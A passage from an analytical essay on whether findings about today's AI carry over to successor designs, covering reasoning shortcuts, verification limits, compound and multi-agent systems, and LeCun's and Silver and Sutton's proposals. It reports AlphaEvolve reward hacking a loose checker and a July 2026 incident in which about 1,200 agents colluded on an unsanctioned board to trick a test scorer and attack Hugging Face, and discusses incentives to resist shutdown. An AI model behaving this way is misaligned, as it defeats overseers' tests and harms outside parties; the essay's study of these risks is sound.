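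The researchers reduced all these rates to zero by making the network read each bit or digit separately. One way is to apply the same small network to each one. It then has to flip all three bits or none, and flipping all three changes the answer. Whether this works depends on the task, because with two switches the network could still reverse both without changing the answer.

It also failed when the training data left out many combinations. With only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, one method's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits themselves. Training on sums and products together worked much better on another set of digits, and all three methods scored above 98 on them.

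Results on real driving scenes were less extreme. A system that had to choose actions such as stopping or turning left scored 71.4 on the actions but 39.4 on the 21 concepts behind them. Shortcuts don't explain all the gap, because a network trained directly on the concept labels scored only 60.3 on them. Adding those labels to the full system's training raised its concept score to 60.5 and lowered its action score to 68.2.

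*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains why a shortcut can be dangerous. A car must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, so its network can confuse the two without making a wrong decision. If an engineer reuses that network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians. The car's explanations would also be wrong, and a proof that it always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is active would not show that it always stops for pedestrians.

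*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that correct decisions alone can't, in general, identify the correct concepts. But designers can sometimes spot the problem before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the one that makes pedestrians and red lights interchangeable. Designers can add a rule that breaks the symmetry, or label some of the concepts. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues report that no remedy tested on the driving data removed every shortcut.

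Programs that work on exact data avoid this problem. FunSearch's coordinates are numbers, so no network has to learn what they refer to. Names in ordinary code can still mislead readers. They don't affect what the code does, so a function called `is_safe` could check something unrelated to safety.

### Readable lines and predictable programs

Even if every symbol in a program is accurately named, a person may be unable to predict what the program does. For example, a program can start with a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1, repeating until it reaches 1. Every line is easy to read, but starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111 steps, during which the number climbs as high as 9,232. Nobody has proved that the program stops for every starting number.

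Longer programs are harder to understand correctly. If a reader understands each line correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of understanding every line is about 90% for a 10-line program and 37% for a 100-line program. A library makes each program shorter, but the reader then has to understand the library too.

A successor with as much knowledge as a chatbot might need an enormous number of rules. If it had ten million, a person reading one every ten seconds would need about 14 years of full-time work to read them all once. Chollet's approach would help if most of intelligence came from a small set of reusable abstractions, but a general assistant also needs a great many facts and exceptions.

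Formal rules can be hard for people to check. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would keep a simulated agent safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules whether or not the rules worked, and people who knew formal methods were often overconfident.

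*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack et al., 2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of small models by hand. They did better with decision trees and simple formulas than with neural networks, which supports the case for explicit rules, but their accuracy fell as the number of operations grew. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) found that people were best at predicting the outputs of a model of apartment prices when it used only two factors and they could see how it worked. But seeing the internals made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

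The models in these studies were tiny, and similar experiments on long programs written by AI are hard to find. FunSearch shows that experts can learn from a short program they have time to study, but not that they could predict how a system with millions of lines would behave.

### The network behind the program

FunSearch uses a language model to propose programs, and that model is as opaque as any other. Its opacity matters less because people can examine the finished function, which runs without the model. But a harmful program can look innocent. The Underhanded C Contest used to invite people to write such programs, and a capable model could presumably write them too.

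The search can also exploit flaws in its checker. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) used AlphaEvolve on many mathematical problems. One problem required arranging points so that certain distances between them were exactly equal, but the checker accepted distances equal to within a tiny error. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same spot, so the checker could not tell the distances apart. This is reward hacking. Writing the answer as a program did not prevent it, but did make it easy to find, because the mathematicians could inspect the points.

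Opacity is a bigger problem when a network has to run the program as well. In 2025 the software engineer Jeremy Berman improved his results on ARC by replacing Python programs with instructions in English. A person can read the instructions, but their effect depends on how a language model interprets them. The system in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) learns its own language of discrete symbols, and a neural network runs the programs. Because a network runs them, gradient descent can improve the programs, which it can't do with ordinary code. But nobody chose the symbols' meanings, so researchers would have to work them out by studying the network, much as they do with features today.

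### What a proof covers

The proof about the water tank does not cover rain. If the tank is open, rain can push the level past 95 centimetres even when the program follows all its rules. A stuck sensor could have the same effect.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects to guaranteed-safe AI. He argues that proofs are about symbols, but people want guarantees about the physical world, which is too complicated to model in enough detail. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a very good model of the human body. He thinks we could at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He also argues that people would have to keep inspecting a deployed machine, because any guarantee about it depends on facts about that machine, and that advances in AI are unlikely to remove these limits soon.

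Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, argues in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach doesn't need a perfect or complete world model. Engineers already rely on approximate models when they certify aircraft and power stations, and a guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that how much detail the model needs depends on the specification and how the system is used, and that the model should overestimate possible effects where feasible. A model of the tank could allow for the heaviest rain on record, and the program could then stop filling it earlier.

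Both sides agree that the guarantee is only as good as the model, so the dispute is about how good a model people can build. Let $q$ be the probability that the world model leaves out something important, and $\varepsilon$ the proven limit on the probability of harm if it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \leq (1 - q)\,\varepsilon + q$$

With invented values of 0.1% for $\varepsilon$ and 5% for $q$, the limit is about 5.1%. Making the proof ten times stronger lowers it only to 5.0%, while halving $q$ lowers it to 2.6%. For a sealed tank, $q$ could be tiny. For an AI that talks to millions of people, Dickson's objection seems right for now, because nobody has a model of society that would let them prove much.

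Experience with verified software suggests that proofs can prevent errors in the code they cover, but only if their assumptions hold. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. It found errors in the middle stages of every compiler tested except CompCert, whose middle stages were verified and which was tested for about six years of processor time. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems, mostly where verified code relied on false assumptions about its environment.

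AI could help to build better world models, but a learned model brings back the problem of trusting a network. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning models in a simplified form that verifiers can analyse and whose error can be measured. That measurement wouldn't cover rare events missing from the data. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions aren't enough to establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, planning or later updates.

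### Turning networks into programs

A developer could also train a network and then extract a program from it. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) did this automatically for small recurrent networks trained on tasks such as adding binary numbers. The method simplified each network, tried to express its internal state as whole numbers or bits, and searched for formulas that described how the state changed. It then wrote the result as Python code. This worked on 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 couldn't solve by writing code directly.

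*Weights to Code* (2026) extends the idea to transformers, but it needs one designed to work in discrete steps. *ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) starts from a language model's written reasoning instead of its weights. Coding agents read a small set of the model's solutions and turn them into a symbolic solver, which can search for programs without the model.

All of these tasks have exact solutions that fit in a short program. There may be no short program for recognising sarcasm or being tactful, and a faithful translation of a network that does these things could be as long and as hard to read as its weights. If an extracted program is only approximate, it may differ from the network on unusual inputs. Developers can avoid this mismatch by deploying the program instead of the network, if the program is good enough.

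### Verdicts and a test of legibility

The first column gives verdicts for a finished program that runs alone, such as a FunSearch function. The second gives verdicts for a system that still uses a network trained by today's methods to read the inputs, choose the steps or interpret the instructions.

| Finding | Finished program alone | Network still in use |
|---|---|---|
| Networks contain readable features | Undercut, since there is no network to read | Intact in the network |
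| Adversarial examples | To be re-measured, since programs can have bugs on unusual inputs | Intact |
| Reward hacking | Tendency intact, frequency to be re-measured | Tendency intact, frequency to be re-measured |
| Helpful, human-like character | Undercut | Intact if the network is a chatbot |
| Tests before release predict use | Intact if the program and its library stay fixed | To be re-measured |

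If the library keeps growing after release, earlier tests become outdated, as they do for a network whose weights keep changing. Engineers could at least list exactly which commands had changed, although working out the effects of those changes might be much harder.

A developer who claims that such a system is legible should have to show it with an experiment. The experimenters should give one group of people the program and another group only examples of its inputs and outputs, then ask both to predict what it will do in new and unusual cases. Some of the programs should contain planted faults, since people tend to approve rules that don't work. If the group with the code doesn't predict clearly better, the code hasn't helped them. The experimenters should repeat the test with programs of increasing size, because success at 50 lines is weak evidence of success at 50,000. Where a network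 supplies the symbols, the experimenters should also compare each symbol with labelled examples, including combinations missing from the training data, such as a pedestrian crossing on a green light.

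## Systems built from many components

FunSearch found its record cap set using a language model, a checker and a database together. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) call this kind of system a compound AI system, defined as one that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components, which can include repeated calls to a model, search tools or other programs. Developers can assemble one from existing parts without training anything, so the combination of components is probably the easiest of the six dimensions to change. A finding about a model can remain true of that model inside a compound system but be a poor guide to how the whole system behaves.

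### From services to agents

The simplest compound systems call one model many times. In 2023, Google reported that its new Gemini model scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To get this score, a program asked the model each question 32 times and used the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. With a single, simpler prompt, the same model scored 83.7%. AlphaCode 2, a Google system for programming contests, generated up to a million candidate programs for a problem and ran them to decide which to keep.

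In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that a collection of AI services could exceed human abilities in every area without anyone building a single agent that did everything. As developers automate the tasks of designing, training and testing AI systems, they can create new services faster. Each service can have a narrow job, a fixed budget and a deadline. A complete collection would include a service for developing new services, so it could also take on unfamiliar work without any part needing long-term goals of its own.

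Gwern Branwen had already argued against this kind of view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He expected AI that acts on its own to outcompete AI that waits for instructions, because it would be more useful and learn better. Later developments partly support both views. Developers split work into many limited calls, but they send most of these calls to the same few general models, which they also train to work alone for hours.

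People disagree about whether compound systems amount to a new paradigm. Zaharia and colleagues contrast them with single models and expect compound systems to remain "a leading paradigm" even as models improve. DeepMind defines the current paradigm broadly enough to include them, since its definition covers tools and agents. *AI System to Model Innovation*, a report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, gives some support to DeepMind's view by suggesting that innovations in compound systems can be early signs of what frontier models will later do. For example, users first got chain of thought by asking for it in their prompts, and developers later trained models to produce it unprompted. The label makes little difference to whether a finding about today's models survives, because a new combination of components can change the cause of the finding under either definition.

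### Why component scores don't determine system scores

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If one mistake ruins the task and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing it is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Now add a checker that catches 90% of mistakes and never rejects correct work, and allow one retry when it catches one. A step then succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong, the checker notices and the retry is right:

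$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.99275$$

The chance of completing all 20 steps rises to about 86%, so a mediocre model in a good system can outperform a better model used alone.

The calculation assumes that the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. But if the first attempt failed because the model misinterpreted the step, the retry will probably fail for the same reason. If the checker is a copy of the same model, it will also tend to miss that model's mistakes. The table uses invented values to show the effect of both problems.

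| Assumption | Success at one step | Success at all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95.0% | 36% |
| Checker catches 90% of mistakes, retry works 95% of the time | 99.3% | 86% |
| Checker catches 90%, retry works 50% of the time | 97.3% | 57% |
| Checker catches 30%, retry works 50% of the time | 95.8% | 42% |

Even the 36% figure depends on how mistakes are distributed across tasks. If the model makes exactly one mistake in every task, at a random step, it gets each step right 95% of the time but never completes a task. If all its mistakes fall in the hardest 5% of tasks, it completes the other 95%. A component score of 95% is therefore compatible with any system score from 0% to 95%.

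Correlated mistakes also limit how much developers can gain by asking several copies of a model and taking the majority answer. With three copies that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If half of each copy's mistakes are instead on questions that every copy gets wrong, the majority of three is right about 94% of the time, and no number of copies can raise that figure above 95%.

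Zaharia and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model solves 30% of programming contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise this to 35%, while sampling many answers and testing each one might raise it to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 30% chance of success and the tests were perfect, five attempts per problem would solve 83% of the problems. But if the model always solves the same 30% and never solves the rest, sampling adds nothing. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to measure repeated attempts at the same problem, as the pass@k studies of reinforcement learning did.

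Letting the copies discuss the problem may not help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research on debates between models in which pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views, so discussion can make the copies' mistakes more correlated.

### One model in two harnesses

The clearest evidence that a system's score can differ from its model's comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

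| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. When Astra solved the same game at the same setting in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter harness.

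This is close to an ideal swap experiment because the weights and the games stayed the same. But it changed two features of the harness at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI's earlier *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why these features matter. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

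OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in its products, so a harness that removes the reasoning puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, as well as the outlet's own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%, so about 55 points of the difference came with the new model and the other 37 with the new harness. The article's headline therefore goes too far, since the model accounts for more of the gain than the harness does.

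ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter harness better indicates what customers can do with the model. Someone testing for dangerous capabilities needs to know what the model can do in the best harness that anyone is likely to build. A test in a plain harness gives only a lower limit, and the result can become outdated after release if someone builds a better harness, even if the weights stay the same. A legal threshold based on training computation would also miss capabilities gained this way.

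The harness can affect oversight as well as capability. In the Standard harness, ARC Prize could read Astra's notes, although they were in a dense shorthand that the model had devised, with entries such as "retract10 to2". It couldn't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved. So outsiders may be able to read much less of a model's reasoning in one harness than in another, even if the model reasons the same way in both.

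### Teams of agents

Many compound systems use several agents, which are models that can take actions and respond to the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and form of organisation. Both were given the same instructions and tools, and a similar total amount of computation.

The study compared four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without checking them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned work and reviewed results. Decentralised teams debated until they agreed. Hybrid teams had a coordinator, but members could also talk to one another. The table gives average success rates on two of the six benchmarks and across all six.

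| Organisation | Financial analysis | Crafting objects in Minecraft | All six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 56.8% | 46.6% |
| Independent | about 55% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| Centralised | 63.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% | 45.2% |

The centralised teams did 81% better than single agents in financial analysis, while the teams of independent agents did 70% worse than single agents in Minecraft. Averaged over all the benchmarks and kinds of team, teamwork lowered performance by only 0.3%.

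Records of individual runs show why the two tasks differed so much. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. Financial analysis divides more naturally because one agent can read company filings while others study regulation and operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings.

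Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that errors caused during a run. Independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and they could not have failed 17 times as often because single agents already failed 53% of the time. In the researchers' statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

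Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. If so, better models will make teams less useful on any given task, although people may then give the teams harder tasks. The rule matched 94% of the cases in one check, but the term for it in their statistical model was no longer clearly significant once they accounted for having only six benchmarks. They used only 20 tasks per combination on two of those benchmarks.

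Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computation, which makes the comparison fair but limits what the results imply. A company with a large budget could give every agent in a team as much computation as a single agent had, or use a team to finish sooner. The study also tested no more than nine agents at a time, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it used. It is good evidence that the right organisation depends on the task, but we can infer little from it about what hundreds of today's agents could do together.

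A preliminary test of 13 mixed teams on a web research task gives little reason to think that combining different models helps in itself, though such models might be expected to share fewer mistakes. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of strong models. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mainly because of their stronger members.

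*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is based on 1,642 records of runs by seven popular open-source systems, which failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks. Six experts studied about 150 of the records and identified 14 kinds of failure. The researchers checked that a language model usually agreed with the experts, then used it to label the full collection.

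The researchers attributed 44% of the failures to the design of the system, 32% to poor coordination between agents and 24% to inadequate checking. In one run, an agent in charge of a phone app had the information that the username had to be a phone number, but didn't pass it to the agent supervising it. The supervisor kept sending an email address, and the task failed. In another run, a team of agents wrote a chess program that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but didn't follow the rules of chess.

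Better design helped even when the underlying model stayed the same. ChatDev, the system that wrote the chess program, is made up of agents that play roles in a software company. Giving the chief executive agent the final say raised success by 9.4%, and adding a check on whether a program met its overall purpose raised it by 15.6%. Cemri and colleagues infer that many failures come from how the agents are organised rather than from the limits of each agent, and they suspect that better models alone won't be enough.

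The failure categories make the first point look stronger than it is. The most common "system design" failure was repeating a step unnecessarily, which a better model might not do. In one system, GPT-4o had 39% fewer design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same design. The failures therefore depend on both the model and the system's design, and a system's failure rate has to be measured again when either changes.

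### The July 2026 incident

All of these teams were small, and their designers intended them to cooperate. In July 2026, a much larger group of OpenAI's agents began cooperating without permission while taking a test of cybersecurity skills in environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

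In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test. This effort led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 of the agents took part. The most common reason they gave in their chains of thought was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it. No single agent could have carried out reward hacking on this scale.

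The group behaved in ways that would be hard to predict from one agent's behavior. An agent started the board after deciding it couldn't solve its own task legitimately, and more than 50 others had posted on it within a few hours. Agents passed unfinished work to others with larger budgets. Some ended their own runs so the rest could learn from what happened.

Communication between agents can greatly increase how many of them learn a forbidden shortcut. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of discovering one. If they can't communicate, an average of 1.2 agents will find it. If they can, there is a 70% chance that at least one will find it, and all 1,200 could then use it. The average number of agents with the shortcut rises from 1.2 to about 840, even though no agent has become better at finding it.

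Many of the agents were already willing to cheat before they met, and the board let them do it more effectively. One internal model was behind most of the activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it. Correcting the internal model's behaviour might well have prevented the attack. The incident therefore doesn't fit Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risks, which are harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. Their plan leaves such risks aside because addressing them often requires new institutions or norms.

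Each agent in this case had a limited task and budget, like the services Drexler proposed, but those limits didn't keep the group's activity within bounds. Drexler anticipated that AI systems might collude, and thought developers could make this difficult by using diverse systems and restricting communication between them. OpenAI's agents were mostly copies of one model, and they found a way to communicate. The incident is strong evidence that these precautions matter, but it doesn't show whether they would have worked.

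The investigators relied on only about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI provided, nearly all from a single week, and they didn't assess the company's safeguards. OpenAI has since said that its agents had been using unsanctioned boards during training since May. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

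### Which properties carry over to the whole system

Access limits often carry over when the model is replaced, because they depend on the software around the model rather than on its behaviour. Zaharia and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions using only the files its user is allowed to read. If the model never receives anyone else's files, it can't reveal them, whatever kind of model it is. An added component breaks the limit if it has wider access and can pass on what it reads. Engineers therefore have to work out what the components can reach together, including every way they can exchange messages.

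Some formal guarantees combine too. If engineers have proved that each component $i$ fails with a probability of at most $p_i$, then

$$P(\text{at least one fails}) \leq \sum_i p_i$$

If each of 20 components has at most a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 2%. Unlike the earlier calculation for a 20-step task, this one holds however the failures are correlated. It is useful only when the components are very reliable, since 20 components with a limit of 5% each give a total limit of 100%.

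Other proofs stop holding when components are combined. The water-tank program, for example, could never raise the level to 95 centimetres by itself. But if two copies control the same tank, both can read a level of 89 centimetres and add the permitted 5, which raises it to 99. Each copy has followed its rules, but the original proof assumed that nothing else was adding water. To get a guarantee for the pair, engineers would have to prove something about how the copies take turns.

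Good behaviour is even less certain to carry over. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can combine individually safe models to cause harm. An agent may also behave differently when its instructions come from another agent, as the simulated traders did when they took over from an agent that had drifted from its goal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the general point that interaction between agents can make existing failures more or less common and create new ones.

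Readable reasoning is still partly useful in systems of many agents. Investigators of the July incident could learn why agents had joined the attack by reading their chains of thought. But Axios reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 580 hours to read them all. To monitor a group of this size as it worked, people would have to rely on other AI systems, which might share the agents' blind spots.

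The verdicts below assume that the models keep the same weights, and that a single agent has a new harness while a large group can communicate freely.

| Finding | One model in a new harness | Small team with set roles | Large group of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside each model | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Scores on tests of capability | To be re-measured | To be re-measured | To be re-measured |
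| Helpful, human-like character | Intact for similar work, otherwise to be re-measured | To be re-measured | To be re-measured |
| Reward hacking | Tendency intact, frequency to be re-measured | Tendency intact, frequency to be re-measured | Tendency intact, frequency and scale to be re-measured |
| People can follow the reasoning | Intact if the harness reveals it | To be re-measured | To be re-measured |
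| Tests of one agent predict use | To be re-measured | To be re-measured | Undercut |

### Testing the whole system

A system with ten components and five versions of each has nearly ten million possible combinations, so developers can't test them all. But they can test the combination they plan to release, and test it again whenever they replace a model or change the harness, even if the new component did well when tested alone.

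*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating systems with several agents, found that faulty runs often finish without any clear error signal, so a test of the whole system should look for failures that produce no such signal. Testers could put a mistake into one agent's work, then count how often it reaches the final result and how often another component catches it. They should also measure how well the checking component catches mistakes the system makes in practice, because a checker that catches 90% of a standard set of errors might catch only 30% of the ones its own system produces.

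The most informative experiment on large groups would vary communication and the number of agents separately. Testers could run 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of an agent on the same tasks, once with a way to exchange messages and once without. If cheating per agent stayed the same in every run, tests of one agent would be a reasonable guide to how large groups behave. If it increased only when the agents could communicate, developers would know to restrict communication, and the results at each size would help them decide how many agents they could safely run together. The tests would need strong isolation, since in July the agents' attack reached a real company.

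## Judging three proposed successors

Most of the experiments so far changed one dimension and kept the others fixed, but proposed successors usually change several at once. Three such proposals come from Yann LeCun, from David Silver and Richard Sutton, and from Steven Byrnes. Whether a finding about today's models would survive under one of them often depends on something the proposal doesn't specify.

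### LeCun's world-model design

LeCun described his design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) begins the case for it with how quickly people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving systems of the time needed millions of trials in simulators and still drove less reliably. LeCun thinks the teenager already has a model of how the world works, learned mostly by watching it. That model would let a new driver predict that the car might skid on snow, even without having driven on it.

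His design has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
- The world model predicts how that state would change after a given action.
- The cost module gives each state a number for how bad it is.
- The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- A short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- A configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

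If $s_0$ is the current state, $P$ the world model's prediction and $C$ the cost, the actor solves

$$\min_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t) \quad \text{where } s_t = P(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

It carries out the first action, $a_1$, and then plans again. LeCun would train the world model as a JEPA, which predicts representations and can ignore details such as moving leaves.

Developers write one part of the cost, the intrinsic cost, and training can't change it. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun bases his case for safety on this separation. A chatbot's values are spread across billions of weights, and developers can influence them only through training. In LeCun's design, developers could write limits on behaviour directly into the intrinsic cost, along with social drives such as finding people's pain unpleasant. The system would apply these limits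 and drives to every plan, and learning couldn't change them.

The limits work only if the world model predicts well. Suppose a robot can carry coffee by a short route with a cost of 2 or a long one with a cost of 5, and hitting a person adds 100. If the world model predicts a collision on the short route, the estimated cost of that route rises to 102 and the robot takes the long one. If it misses the collision, the estimate stays at 2 and the robot takes the short route.

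Byrnes makes a different objection in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that a suitable cost is possible in principle, since something in the human brain produces kindness, but he says nobody knows how to write one. Some of the drives LeCun suggests would work against human control. A robot that avoids "hunger", measured by its battery level, has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging. Removing that drive wouldn't be enough, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give a system reasons to gain resources and stay switched on.

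Social drives are harder still. LeCun's paper gives them only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how developers might build them. People would label video frames for whether someone nearby seemed happy or in pain, and developers would train a network on the labels and freeze it inside the cost module. The planner would then search for anything that scored well. It might keep people on heroin drips so that they kept thanking it, or find adversarial examples for its own cost module, such as films with odd textures that the network misclassified as human joy.

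More search makes this problem worse. Suppose all plans are equally good, but the cost module's score for each one has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring of 32 plans will then be overrated by about 2.1 points, and the best-scoring of a million by about 4.9. Byrnes's objection is therefore stronger for a general system with many possible actions than for a factory controller that can move only a few valves and measures temperature directly. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, lists industrial process control among the uses for its systems.

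LeCun founded AMI after leaving Meta in November 2025, and it has raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The company says its systems will have persistent memory and be "controllable and safe", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. LeCun has given no date for its first world model. He accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code but denies that this will lead to human-level intelligence.

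Published research on this design still concerns short physical tasks. TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot data. In controlled laboratories, it then completed 65% to 80% of tasks picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. LeCun and Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president of world models, co-wrote *H-JEPA* (2026), which stacks several world models. The top one predicts furthest ahead, and the states in its plan become subgoals for the one below. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), an inaccurate subgoal at the top can cause errors at every lower level. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that a related system raised success on long tasks from 10.9% to 46.2%, which is still less than half.

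Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) explains a November 2026 preprint on world models with the example of a boat that an unknown current pushes off course. In the preprint, Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku prove that a model trained only on what happened can't, by itself, determine where the boat would have gone on another heading in the same current. They propose combining the model's predictions with the observed result. In the simplest case, if the boat ended up 3 metres east of the prediction, the model shifts its prediction for the other heading 3 metres east. In four simulators, this raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. Such a method could help engineers distinguish a bad plan from bad luck after an accident, but it works only under certain physical conditions.

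All these results measure how well a system predicts or reaches a goal. They provide no evidence yet that a cost module can make a general system safe.

### The era of experience

Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton set out their proposal in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitation can't take AI far beyond what people already know, and that high-quality human data is running out. An agent that learns by acting can keep producing new data, which improve as the agent does. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

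Silver and Sutton expect four changes. Agents will learn from one continuing stream of experience that lasts for months or years, instead of from separate conversations. They will act on the world directly, through sensors, software and laboratory equipment. Their rewards will come from measured results, such as a patient's heart rate or the strength of a new material, instead of a person's opinion of their answers. And they will plan in whatever terms work best. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and would have needed experiments to discover it was wrong.

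A long stream changes how much the distant future matters. Reinforcement learners commonly multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If a step is a day, a reward a year away counts for about 3% of its value when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and about 69% when $\gamma$ is 0.999. An agent with the higher $\gamma$ has much more reason to gather resources now and to avoid anything that might switch it off.

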